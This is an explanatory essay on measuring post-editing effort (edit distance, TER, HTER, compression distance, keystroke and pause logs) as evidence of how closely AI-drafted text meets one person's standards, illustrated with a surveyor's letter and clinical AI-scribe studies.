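# Post-editing effort as a measure of how closely AI output meets one person's standards

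## What post-editing effort is and why it might show fit to one person

Post-editing is revising text that a machine has produced. The term comes from machine translation. O'Brien explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (2022) that early users sent a text to the system, waited for the translation and edited it afterwards, hence "post". Post-editing effort is the amount of work a person has to do to revise the text. Translation researchers have long used it to judge machines, reasoning that worse output takes more work to repair.

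AI agents now draft letters, reports, clinical notes and computer code, and some researchers apply the same reasoning to judge how closely a draft meets one person's standards. If that person corrects it heavily, it may have fallen far short of what they wanted, and if they send it unchanged, it may have been just right, but either inference can be wrong.

### A letter and its corrections

Take a building surveyor who has inspected a cracked wall and asks an AI agent to write to the owner. The agent produces this:

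> Dear Mr Hale, I hope you are well. Following my visit on 14 March, I can confirm that movement in the extension's foundations caused the crack in your rear wall. Repairs will cost around £4,000. I recommend a drain survey before any work starts. Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions.

She makes some changes and sends this:

> Dear Mr Hale, Following my visit on 12 March, I think that movement in the extension's foundations caused the crack in your rear wall. I suggest a drain survey before any work starts. Please do not hesitate to contact me with any questions.

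The *draft* is the agent's output as she first receives it, and the *final version* is the text as she leaves it. Her *standard* is what she would accept, on careful review, as her own finished work. She has never written most of it down. For example, she doesn't open with pleasantries when the news is bad, or state a cause as certain until someone has looked at the drains. She never puts a price in a first letter, because owners remember the figure and forget that it was approximate. She always tells owners to notify their insurer, and she dislikes the phrase "please do not hesitate".

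A *departure* is a place where the draft does not meet that standard, whether or not she edits it. This draft has six: the pleasantry, the wrong date, the word "confirm", the price, the closing formula and the missing line about the insurer. She fixed four of them. She also changed "recommend" to "suggest", though on another day she would have left it alone, and on reflection she would accept either word.

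The definition needs the words "on careful review" because she can fail to apply her standard on a busy afternoon. She did send the letter with the closing formula still in it. But if sending a text were enough to show that it met her standard, every letter she sent would meet it automatically, and an edit count could never be wrong about anything she left unchanged.

### Correctness, saved effort and fit

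Whether the draft is correct is a separate question from whether it saved her effort or meets her standard. Anyone would call the date wrong, but the price may be accurate and still break her rule. A draft that broke most of her rules could still save her ten minutes compared with writing from scratch.

Medical records suggest that a draft can be correct and still fall well short of one person's standard. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. The physicians scored some of the drafts for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, with 4.0 meaning no concerns. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 notes they scored a 4.0. Yet in the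 21 notes from that specialty with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words, against 8.3% in family practice. When scoring, physicians also had to consider whether the draft left out anything they "would have included", so the scores already covered part of the personal standard. The sample is small, with only three such specialists, and the scored and edited notes may not be the same ones. Still, errors alone seem unlikely to account for changes to a third of the words.

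It is often unclear from an edit alone whether it corrected a fault or suited one person's preferences. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain, which the physician replaced with a 59-word reply. The physician may have been removing errors or clutter, or may just prefer short messages. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts and final versions from 200 clinical encounters and found clinicians changing "due to" into "likely due to", much as the surveyor replaced "confirm" with "think". That might correct a false claim, or it might reflect one doctor's caution. Guo and colleagues had only the texts, and they say they cannot tell whether an edit reflects individual style, local norms or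 tolerance for risk. They did establish that most of the editing was not a matter of taste, since tests, procedures and lab orders figured in 40.0% of the edited passages and language style in about 7%.

A draft can also fit well without saving effort. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies at a university hospital in Groningen, where clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page. When they kept a real part of the draft (at least a 10% match), a median of 86% of its words appeared in the message they sent, which suggests a decent fit. But replying took a median of 153 seconds with these drafts and 157 from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing took less time, but the reading beforehand took more. The replies built on drafts were also longer, at 54 words against 34, so clinicians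 produced more text in about the same time. Because they chose when to use a draft, the two sets of messages may have differed from the outset.

Other hospitals report similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt their workload had lightened. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations in which drafts could sometimes add editing work.

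Translation research has mostly focused on correctness and saved effort. O'Brien says a good post-editor makes few "preferential" changes, meaning changes that are not strictly necessary. Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort*, told their participants to ignore stylistic problems and aim for medium quality. This approach is sensible for comparing translation systems, but it discards much of the evidence of what the surveyor in particular will accept. Deleting "I hope you are well" is a preferential edit, but it is also a reliable sign of her standard.

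Without such instructions, people edit very differently. *Human editing of NLG texts* (Reiter, 2020) describes an earlier system that drafted weather forecasts for professional forecasters to correct. Some forecasters fixed only mistakes, while others rewrote many forecasts in their own preferred style. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of that spread must come from differences in patients and specialties, but some very likely comes from the physicians themselves.

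### Three kinds of effort

The standard way to break down post-editing effort comes from Hans-Peter Krings, whose study appeared in English in 2001. His participants edited on paper in front of a camera, and the machine translation he used was far worse than today's. *Time Is Effort* (2025) still uses his breakdown, and notes that researchers have extended the study of post-editing effort to text summarization and grammar correction.

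*Technical effort* is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text, such as when the surveyor selects the sentence about the £4,000 and presses delete. A keyboard log records this work directly. Edit distance, the smallest number of permitted changes that turns one text into another, estimates it from the draft and the final version alone. Translation researchers usually compute edit distance with measures called TER and HTER.

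*Temporal effort* is the time the work takes. Changing "14" to "12" needs a couple of keystrokes, but first she has to find the visit in her diary, which takes two minutes.

*Cognitive effort* is the thinking behind an edit. Krings defined it by the "type and extent" of the mental processes needed to correct a deficiency. Replacing "can confirm" with "think" takes little typing, but the surveyor has weighed what she saw on site, what the drains might show and what Mr Hale's insurer might make of the word. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have asked people to think aloud, timed their pauses and tracked their eyes. Moorkens and colleagues measured how often, and for how long, a translator's gaze rested on the text. Thinking aloud slows the work, however, and Krings found that people worked roughly 30% faster without it.

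The surveyor also read "please do not hesitate", disliked it, considered changing it and moved on. That took thought and a few seconds, but no keystrokes. So an editor can spend effort on a sentence without changing it, and even a perfect draft takes work to read. The review *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* reports that Krings found cognitive effort to be generally higher in post-editing than in translating from scratch, though some later eye-tracking studies found the opposite.

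Technical effort is useful for judging fit because the number of edits can fall to zero, whereas editing always takes some time and thought, if only to read the text. However, making no edits doesn't necessarily mean that the text fully meets the person's standards.

### From departure to recorded edit

Reading an edit as a sign of a departure assumes a chain of four links:

1. The draft departs from the person's standard.
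2. The person notices.
3. The person thinks the departure worth fixing.
4. The fix ends up in the record.

When all four links hold, as they did for the price, a departure adds to the count. If any later link fails, the departure remains and the count is too low.

The missing line about the insurer went uncorrected because the person didn't notice it was missing. Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page points to them. People also miss visible errors, even in work where errors matter. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes research in which physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the AI-drafted patient messages that contained errors. A physician could also have seen an error and chosen to leave it, but with factual mistakes and harmful omissions, it is more likely that the physician missed it.

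The surveyor noticed the closing formula, so the chain broke one step later, when she decided that removing it wasn't worth the trouble. Her standard had not changed. She would cut the phrase from a letter she was proud of, but this was a routine letter at the end of the day.

Gaps in the record are less obvious and can be large. Suppose she had hated the draft, closed it and written her own letter in a new window. A system that logs only edits to drafts would record nothing, though she had rejected the whole draft. In Groningen, clinicians started 42% of replies from a blank page, but that doesn't always mean they rejected the draft. Some may hardly have read it, since those who started blank began writing a median of 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept much of the draft. She might also tell the agent to try again and then edit the second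 attempt. If the log keeps only the last draft, it won't show what was wrong with the earlier one.

A person can also edit text that already meets their standards, such as by changing "recommend" to "suggest", which raises the edit count. Reiter thinks some of the forecasters' changes probably made the texts worse for readers, so an edit may not even be an improvement.

The surveyor's letter had six departures, and she made five edits. The numbers are close only because she made one needless edit, which partly offset the two departures she left. Five edits could also come from a careful reader who fixed all five departures in a draft, or from a tired one who fixed five of ten. The size of an edit also doesn't show how important it is. She deleted or replaced fourteen words, ten of them in the two sentences she cut. Softening "can confirm" to "think" accounts for only two, though it is probably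 the change she would defend hardest.

### Why researchers want this signal

Edits are appealing as a measure mostly for practical reasons, despite the many ways they can go wrong. People edit drafts because they need the result, so their ordinary work produces the evidence and nobody has to pay for it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, contrast this with the usual way of collecting human preferences for training language models, in which annotators rank responses that someone else has given them.

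Edits may also reveal rules that the person could not state. Gao and colleagues point out that users may not be fully aware of their own preferences, or may leave them out of the request. The surveyor might never think to tell an agent to keep prices out of a first letter, yet she deletes them whenever she sees them there.

The other attraction of post-editing effort is that the editor has a stake in the result. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that it is fair to assume users' edits are of reasonable quality, because users are solving their own problem. They infer, without qualification, that more edits mean a more deficient response, and they call an untouched response an "empty edit" with a cost of zero. The argument about stakes is good, but it applies mainly to the parts of a person's standard that have immediate consequences.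 The surveyor needs Mr Hale to get a sound letter by five o'clock, which gives her a reason to fix the date but only a weak reason to fix the closing formula.

Ratings and questionnaires can cover what editing doesn't measure, if people fill them in. UC Davis's hospital asked each physician to rate 20 notes on a form that took a median of 38 seconds. Despite repeated reminders, the median physician rated 11, and the ratings covered 4.7% of the 7,545 notes. Collecting the editing figures took no extra work from the physicians, but technical problems at the vendor limited note-level figures to 960 notes.

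Ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. Moorkens and colleagues had six experienced translators mark 80 machine-translated segments red, amber or green according to how much editing each would need. All six agreed on 13 segments. In this small sample, the ratings predicted the later editing effort only moderately well. A developer who wants one quality score per segment can treat the disagreement between translators as noise and average the ratings to remove it, but part of that disagreement may be what someone needs to learn a single translator's standard.

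## Counting the edits between a draft and its final version

Many systems that track editing keep only the draft and the final version, and edit distance expresses the difference between them as one number. The score for the surveyor's edits to her letter can be 5, 14 or 69, or 26% or 33%, depending on which changes the method allows, how much weight it gives each one and what the researcher divides the total by.

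### Levenshtein distance

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the best-known edit distance in 1965, for work on error-correcting codes. It allows three kinds of edit, each counted as one: inserting a symbol, deleting a symbol, and substituting one symbol for another. The symbols can be letters or whole words.

This table shows the word edits in the surveyor's change from "I can confirm that" to "I think that". Each cell gives the number of edits needed to turn the draft's words up to that row into the final version's words up to that column.

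| | (nothing) | I | think | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **I** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **can** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **confirm** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **that** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The top row and the left-hand column are easy to fill in, since turning nothing into three words takes three insertions and turning four words into nothing takes four deletions. Every other cell takes the cheapest of three options:

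- the cell above plus one, for deleting the draft's word;
- the cell to the left plus one, for inserting the final version's word;
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus one if the two words differ and plus nothing if they match.

The distance is the number in the bottom right-hand corner. There "that" matches "that", so the cell copies the 2 diagonally above it.

Two different pairs of edits give that distance of 2. She could have deleted "can" and replaced "confirm" with "think", or replaced "can" with "think" and deleted "confirm". She may also have made more edits, such as typing "believe" before settling on "think". The distance is the minimum number of edits needed. The actual number is usually higher, and only a revision log can show it.

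An edit's weight depends on whether it is measured in words or letters. This table counts her five edits both ways, leaving out punctuation and the spaces between sentences.

| Edit | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "I hope you are well" | 5 | 19 |
| "14" to "12" | 1 | 1 |
| "can confirm" to "think" | 2 | 10 |
| Delete "Repairs will cost around £4,000" | 5 | 31 |
| "recommend" to "suggest" | 1 | 8 |
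| Total | 14 | 69 |

In characters, swapping "recommend" for "suggest", which she had no need to do, weighs eight times as much as correcting the date.

The weight given to each kind of edit is also a choice. Jurafsky, in *Minimum Edit Distance*, counts a substitution as two edits, as if it were a deletion followed by an insertion, which makes the distance from "intention" to "execution" 8. If a substitution counts as one edit, the distance is 5.

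### Translation edit rate

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. If the surveyor moves a 40-word paragraph to the top of a long report, the count can rise by 80, from 40 deletions and 40 insertions. This is a serious drawback in translation, where a phrase can often go in several places without changing the meaning.

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, dealt with it by adding a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of neighbouring words to another place. Their translation edit rate (TER) compares a machine translation with one or more reference translations, which are human translations of the same passage:

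TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the references

The edits are insertions, deletions and substitutions of single words, plus shifts. Each counts as one edit, no matter how many words a shift moves or how far. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. If there are several references, the count uses the closest one.

In their example, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine's version is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". One shift moves "this week" after "denied", two substitutions change "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia", and one insertion adds "American". That makes 4 edits for 13 reference words, or 31%. Without the shift, the minimum is 6 edits, or 46%.

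Finding the cheapest mixture of shifts and other edits is far harder than filling in a table. Snover and colleagues cite Shapira and Storer, in *Edit Distance with Move Operations*, for the result that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody has a method that is sure to finish quickly on long texts. TER therefore uses a greedy search, which takes the best immediate step without looking ahead:

1. Work out the Levenshtein distance in words.
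2. Try the permitted shifts, and make the one that lowers this distance most.
3. Repeat until no shift lowers it.
4. Add the number of shifts to the distance that remains.

To keep the search short, the program moves words only if they exactly match the reference words at their destination and neither their current position nor the destination is already correctly matched. A shift that lowers the distance by only one leaves the total unchanged, because the shift counts as one edit. The program makes it anyway, since Snover and colleagues found that the resulting match looked more correct and often led to further reductions later. A greedy search can miss the combination with the fewest edits, so a TER score is sometimes slightly higher than the true minimum.

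Snover and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary" to count every shift the same, however many words it moves and however far. This made little difference in their data, because most shifts moved a single word by fewer than seven places. It would matter more for someone who restructures whole documents.

### Counting against a corrected version

The machine's version of the Saudi sentence is fluent and lacks only the word "American", yet it scores 31% because three of the four edits replace one acceptable wording with another. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) avoids counting such replacements by using a corrected version of the machine's own output as the reference. An editor corrects the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the researcher counts the edits between the two versions. Here the editor would only need to add "American", which makes one edit in 13,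 or 8%.

When someone edits an AI agent's draft for their own use, the final version is already a corrected version of this kind. An edit rate for the surveyor's letters is therefore close to HTER, except that HTER's editors are told to change as little as possible.

Snover and colleagues tested HTER on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. One system was among the best in a 2004 evaluation and the other among the weaker ones. Four editors who spoke only English corrected the output, with two editors per translation, taking three to seven minutes per sentence. The researchers coached them to minimise the edit rate, mostly by teaching them which changes TER counts, and the editing software displayed the current number of edits. The researchers thought that without this guidance, editors would save effort by copying in one of the reference translations, which would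 inflate the count.

The mean edit rate was 49.6% against four ordinary references and 33.5% against the corrected versions, so about a third of what TER had counted as error was probably different wording. In an earlier pilot, more experienced editors had cut the rate by half, which suggests the score depends partly on the editor's skill at correcting a sentence with few changes. The four editors' own averages ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%, but they didn't all correct the same sentences, which may explain some of the gap.

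Other editors then checked every corrected sentence without seeing the machine's output, and changed a further 0.63 words per sentence on average. Nearly all of these changes fixed small oversights, such as errors of tense or verb agreement. They raised the average HTER because the first editors had kept too much of the system's wording. The first editors had left these faults in place despite being coached and having minutes to spend on each sentence. Nobody checks the surveyor's letters a second time, so similar faults would stay in the final version and look like text she approved of.

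The researchers then compared the edit rates with two judges' scores for fluency and accuracy. The correlation with the judges' average score was 0.630 for HTER and 0.539 for TER with four references, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.478.

HTER also predicted the judges' average better than it predicted either judge alone (0.506 and 0.575), probably because averaging cancels out some of each judge's random error.

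### A larger test

HTER became a standard substitute for human judgment in translation research. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, argued that too little evidence supported this use. The 2006 experiment covered one language pair, with at most two editors per translation. Its two systems came from opposite ends of the quality range, which can exaggerate a correlation because the difference is so easy to detect. Editors were also coached to minimise the edits that TER counts, which gave HTER an unfair advantage over rival formulas.

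Graham and colleagues repeated the test on nine language pairs. They used translations from 131 systems and collected 15 to 80 ratings of each translation from crowd workers. The editors were volunteers who had no coaching and didn't know the purpose of the work, though their instructions asked for as few changes as possible. The correlations between HTER and the averaged ratings ranged from 0.543 for English to German to 0.779 for German to English, and three of the nine were below 0.6.

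The choice of formula mattered much less than whether the output was compared with a human correction of it. HBLEU, which counts matching runs of words instead of edits, did significantly better than HTER on two language pairs, with no significant difference on the other seven. But when Graham and colleagues used an ordinary reference in place of the corrected version, TER's correlations dropped to between 0.041 and 0.508.

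Graham and colleagues also found translations that editors had left unchanged but raters had marked down. In one, the editor had missed ungrammatical Spanish, so the edit count of zero was misleading. In another, "a straightforward man" had become "a simple man" in Spanish. That is a defensible translation, but the raters were comparing it with a reference that meant "a sincere man", so the low rating was unfair. For judging programs that predict translation quality, Graham and colleagues recommended replacing HTER with direct assessment, in which many people rate each translation on a 100-point scale. When they ranked 17 such programs, the one that came first by human ratings came fifth by HTER.

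Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, replied that the right measure depends on the purpose. They had five professional translators edit the same 1,047 segments, machine-translated from English to Spanish. HTER ranked the segments by editing time better than direct assessment did, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.52. This is good evidence that HTER measures work, but weak evidence that it measures fit, because a draft can fit a person's standards well and still take a long time to check.

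Translation evaluation has since moved towards having people mark individual errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of ten leading systems and human translations, helped to establish this approach. In its most detailed form, professional translators record the specifics of each error. *Remedy* (2025) describes this form as the most reliable for good translations. In a simpler form, annotators mark only the faulty stretch of text and whether the fault is minor or major. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in this year's main evaluation marked 561,481 such stretches across 48 systems. For quick automatic scoring, researchers often use neural networks such as COMET, which learn to predict human ratings.

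Edit distance compares poorly with neural metrics such as COMET on recent output. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, had German speakers mark errors in a sample of commercial translations. TER, measured against the final human version, had a correlation of 0.195 with the resulting scores, while one version of COMET reached 0.404. When most drafts are nearly right, there are few edits to count, and many of those may be matters of taste.

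The surveyor could likewise highlight everything she dislikes in a draft. This would measure departures from her standards more directly than any edit count, but it would take extra work.

### Pasted and rearranged text

Suppose the surveyor adds the missing information about the insurer by pasting a 60-word paragraph from an old letter. Word-level Levenshtein distance and TER both count 60 insertions, though the paste took her a few seconds and fixed one departure from her standards.

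Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, offer a measure that handles this better. It uses a compression method called Lempel-Ziv-77, which reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each one the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier. Repetitive text produces few phrases. If S is the draft, T is the final version and LZ is the number of phrases, the distance is:

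d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

Here S | T means the draft followed by the final version, with a marker between them. The distance is the number of extra phrases that the final version adds to the draft. If the surveyor moves or duplicates a paragraph of any length, the distance grows by only about one phrase, because the same words already occur in the draft. Cutting a paragraph also adds little, since the text on either side of the cut is still in the draft. If the surveyor pastes in text from another source, such as the old letter, the researcher can add that source to the draft before computing the distance, so that the pasted text also counts as a repeat. The calculation is fast even for long documents.

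To test compression distance, Devatine and Abraham had a language model answer 200 French accounting questions. Four people with accounting experience then corrected every answer, with an expert's text to draw on. When the expert's text was added to the draft, compression distance correlated with editing time at 0.81, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.28 for TER.

Part of that lead comes from adding the expert's text, which puts Levenshtein distance and TER at a disadvantage because they then count the removal of everything the editor didn't use. Without the added text, the correlations were 0.71 for compression, 0.68 for Levenshtein and 0.42 for TER. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0.81 for compression with the text and 0.68 for Levenshtein without it, and most of that gain comes from including the text the editor could paste from.

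Without such a source, compression distance loses most of its advantage. It performed almost as well as Levenshtein distance, and no better, on the translations from Scarton and colleagues, where the editing software didn't directly support moving blocks of text. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar correlations with editing time for the two measures, 0.582 for compression and 0.587 for Levenshtein, in logs of people revising AI suggestions as they wrote. Compression distance is therefore worth using for someone who often pastes from old documents, provided the system can find those documents.

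### What to divide by, and what to leave out

Long texts get more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide the number of edits by a word count. The surveyor's draft had 54 words and her final version had 43, so her 14 word edits are 26% of the draft or 33% of the final version. HTER would divide by the length of independent reference translations. Snover and colleagues kept the corrected version out of the denominator because "crafty annotators" could have lowered their scores by making it longer. An office letter has no independent reference, so the denominator has to be the length of either the draft or the final version.

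The choice of whether to divide edits by the length of the draft or of the final version can make one person look harder to please than another. In the pilot of AI-drafted clinic notes at UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues used a figure from the software's vendor, who divided word edits by the length of the final note. Suppose two physicians each receive a 200-word draft, and one cuts 50 words while the other adds 50. Dividing by the final length gives 33% for the first and 20% for the second, while dividing by the draft's length gives 25% for both. Some of the variation between physicians in that pilot may therefore reflect a preference for shorter notes. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) points out that dividing by the draft's length can give a rate above 100% when the editor adds more than the original length.

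Edit rates are unstable on short texts, whichever denominator is used. Changing one word of a three-word reply gives 33%, and changing three words of a 300-word report gives 1%. The two rates average 17%, but the pooled rate, four edits in 303 words, is 1.3%. For one person's correspondence, the average of the rates could depend mostly on how many one-line replies the person sends. Hämmerl and colleagues found TER unstable on short segments and used a different measure for that reason.

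Another option is to count changed blocks and ignore their length. The surveyor's letter has five, one for each edit, which is closer than 14 or 69 to the number of departures she fixed. *Knowledge Pull Requests* includes such a count, but only for inserted or replaced blocks. Her letter's count would be 3, which would leave out the deleted pleasantry and the deleted price.

Researchers also clean up texts before comparing them. *StepWrite* (2025), a study of a tool for writing by voice, removed extra spaces, line breaks and formatting to focus on substantial revisions. That is reasonable for most purposes, but it can hide edits that some people care about a great deal. Hämmerl and colleagues report that translators react strongly to a missing non-breaking space, the character that keeps a French exclamation mark on the same line as the word before it. If a person's standards include how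 a page looks, cleaning can remove some of the edits that show whether the output met them.

### Small edits that matter, large edits that don't

If a draft says "The rear wall is not in danger of collapse" and the surveyor deletes "not", she has made one edit, which may keep someone from standing under the wall. In another draft, she changes "You will receive the full report from me on Friday" to "My complete findings should reach your inbox before the weekend". That is ten edits by Levenshtein distance or TER, though Mr Hale learns much the same thing from either sentence.

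Scarton and colleagues give a similar pair from translation. In one sentence, a missing "not" turns a warning against buying a product into a recommendation, and a single edit fixes it. Another, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", is clumsy but understandable, and needs at least five edits. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) found the same mismatch when language models did the editing. The models' revisions changed TER by as much as 47.96 points but barely changed a COMET score, which suggests most of the edits were harmless rewordings.

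Several groups have tried giving edits different weights. Hämmerl and colleagues score a draft out of 100 by its similarity to the corrected version, then subtract another 20 points if the reviewer had to correct a number, a web address or a term marked as not for translation. Fang and colleagues give more weight to changes in facts and key terms. Their example is a temperature corrected from 273 K to 298 K, which changes only two digits but might require the writer to check the laboratory records. On their writing logs, this weighting raised the correlation with editing time from 0.587 to 0.686. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) proposes a more general method. A language model represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, once with all the edits made and once with a single edit left out. The difference between the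 two lists indicates how much that edit changed the meaning.

Weighting edits by how much they change the meaning would help with the surveyor's edit to the date, but less with her deletion of pleasantries, because cutting "I hope you are well" hardly changes what the letter tells Mr Hale. Such weights will tend to discount many of the edits that set her apart from other surveyors. To measure how closely a draft meets her standards, the weights would have to reflect how much each edit matters to her.

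### Whose judgment the count predicts

The correlations of 0.630 and 0.543 to 0.779 are between edit counts and the averaged judgments of strangers, who hadn't done the editing and were rating translations for general quality. Graham and colleagues also rescaled each rater's scores before averaging, to remove differences in how harsh or generous people were. This is a sensible way to test a measure of translation systems. The results are also partly relevant to the surveyor, because she shares many standards with everyone else, such as getting the date right. But they can't show whether an edit count tracks her rule about prices, because averaging over many people removes that kind of preference.

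Even professional editors differ when they work on the same drafts. The five translators in the study by Scarton and colleagues had average HTER scores from 0.25 to 0.32. Outsiders also often fail to see the point of an edit. When Hämmerl and colleagues compared scores for machine translations and the final human versions, the human version scored higher 61% of the time, the machine version did 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. Some of the edits that didn't raise the score may have been needless, but others may have followed a client's style guide or preferred terms, which an outsider would have no reason to reward.

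To test the edit count for the surveyor, a researcher would need her to go through a batch of drafts slowly and mark every departure from her standards. The researcher would then compare those marks with the edits she makes on ordinary working days. The translation studies did not need this test because they were designed to find which system was better for everyone.

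## Time, keystrokes and pauses in revision logs

Edit distance compares only the draft and the final version. A *revision log* records each change made between them, with its time, its position in the text, and the characters the person inserted or deleted.

Translation researchers have used such logs since about the 1990s. Michael Carl's paper in *AMTA 2012 Workshop on Post-Editing Technology and Practice* (O’Brien, Simard and Specia, 2012) describes a public database of 456 recorded sessions, 129 of them post-editing. The software logs every keystroke, including typos, deletions and cursor movements, and usually the person's gaze. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) logged 18 professional translators working from English into six languages. For each sentence, their data include editing time, the number of keystrokes of each type, and the number and length of pauses.

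### Two routes to the same sentence

Suppose the surveyor has corrected the date in her letter and now changes "I can confirm that" to "I think that". In a quick session, she reads the sentence for six seconds, selects "can confirm" with the mouse, types "think" over it and moves on at eight seconds. In a slow session, the same change produces this log, in which positions count characters from the start of the sentence:

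| Seconds | Position | Action | Keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | | Opens the sentence | 0 |
| 20.0 | 35–45 | Selects "can confirm" with the mouse | 0 |
| 20.5–21.7 | 35–41 | Types "believe" over it | 7 |
| 36.7–37.9 | 41–35 | Deletes "believe" letter by letter | 7 |
| 38.1–40.1 | 35–45 | Types "can confirm" again | 11 |
| 65.1 | 35–45 | Selects "can confirm" with the mouse | 0 |
| 65.6–66.4 | 35–39 | Types "think" over it | 5 |
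| 67.0 | | Moves to the next sentence | 0 |

Both sessions end with the same sentence, so any edit distance gives them the same score.

Editing time is the last time stamp minus the first. The keystroke count is the number of key presses, which researchers often split into typing, deleting and moving around. A pause is a gap between two logged events that exceeds some threshold. Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing*, discuss three measures built from pauses:

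- pause ratio = total pause time ÷ total editing time
- pause-to-word ratio = number of pauses ÷ number of words
- average pause ratio = average length of a pause ÷ average time per word

The third is simply the first divided by the second. With a threshold of 300 milliseconds and a sentence of 22 words, the two sessions compare like this:

| Measure | Quick session | Slow session |
|---|---|---|
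| Word edits | 2 | 2 |
| Editing time | 8.0 s | 67.0 s |
| Keystrokes | 5 | 30 |
| Pauses | 3 | 6 |
| Total pause time | 7.2 s | 61.6 s |
| Pause ratio | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Pause-to-word ratio | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Average pause ratio | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The pause ratio barely changes, because pause time and total time both increase in the slow session. The pause-to-word ratio doubles and the average pause ratio halves, and Lacruz and colleagues treat both changes as signs of greater mental effort. They argue that difficult edits tend to involve clusters of short pauses, which raise the number of pauses but add little to the total pause time. They think this is why O'Brien had earlier found no link between the pause ratio and text features that are hard to translate by machine.

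The pause threshold has to be longer than the gaps in ordinary typing, which often run to 150 milliseconds or more. Lacruz and colleagues tried thresholds from 200 to 500 milliseconds and found that the resulting pause-to-word ratios correlated with each other at 0.90 or higher. They chose 300 milliseconds because some of the pauses counted at 200 were probably just slow typing.

### Effort required and effort spent

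HTER counts only the fewest edits needed to turn the draft into its corrected version, so Lacruz and colleagues call it a measure of required technical effort rather than the effort the editor actually made. Their example is an editor who starts an edit, changes their mind and restores the original. HTER is then zero, although the editor has typed, deleted and thought. If the surveyor had stopped at 40.1 seconds in the slow session, she would have made 25 keystrokes and ended with "can confirm" unchanged.

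"Required" here means required to produce her final text, whether or not her standard called for the edit, so her needless change from "recommend" to "suggest" counts in full.

Lacruz and colleagues tested how closely the two kinds of effort agree by having five translation students correct English machine translations of Spanish talks, 90 short segments each. The pause-to-word ratio and HTER correlated at 0.75. That is high, but some of the correlation is almost automatic, since each separate edit usually involves a pause or two. The researchers also pooled the five students' data, so the figure reflects differences between people as well as between sentences.

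They then looked at which errors were associated with more pauses. An editor can fix some errors, such as "he drink the coffee", from the translation alone. For others, such as "Helen Monica helps", the editor has to check the original to find out who helps whom. Errors per word correlated with pauses at 0.56 for errors that needed the original and 0.43 for the rest. The surveyor's wrong date resembles an error that needs the original, because she has to check her diary to correct it.

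### How well the measures agree

If time, edits and attention all measured the same thing, they would rise and fall together. Moorkens and colleagues tested this with the 80 segments that their six translators had rated for expected effort. Two of the translators dropped out after the rating. At least two weeks after it, the other four edited the same segments while an eye tracker recorded their *fixations*, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

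The ratings were a poor start. Each rater's scores correlated with the group average at only 0.373, even though that average included the rater's own scores. The averaged ratings did better as predictions, as the first column of this table of correlations shows:

| | Predicted effort | Editing time | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 0.492 | | 0.524 |
| TER | 0.652 | 0.524 | |
| Number of fixations | 0.411 | 0.942 | 0.432 |
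| Average length of a fixation | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.759 |

The number of fixations is nearly another measure of time, since people who look at a sentence for longer fixate on it more often. The average length of a fixation was instead associated with the amount of editing. Time and the amount of editing were only moderately related, and Moorkens and colleagues conclude that some segments had problems that took a long time to solve but needed few changes.

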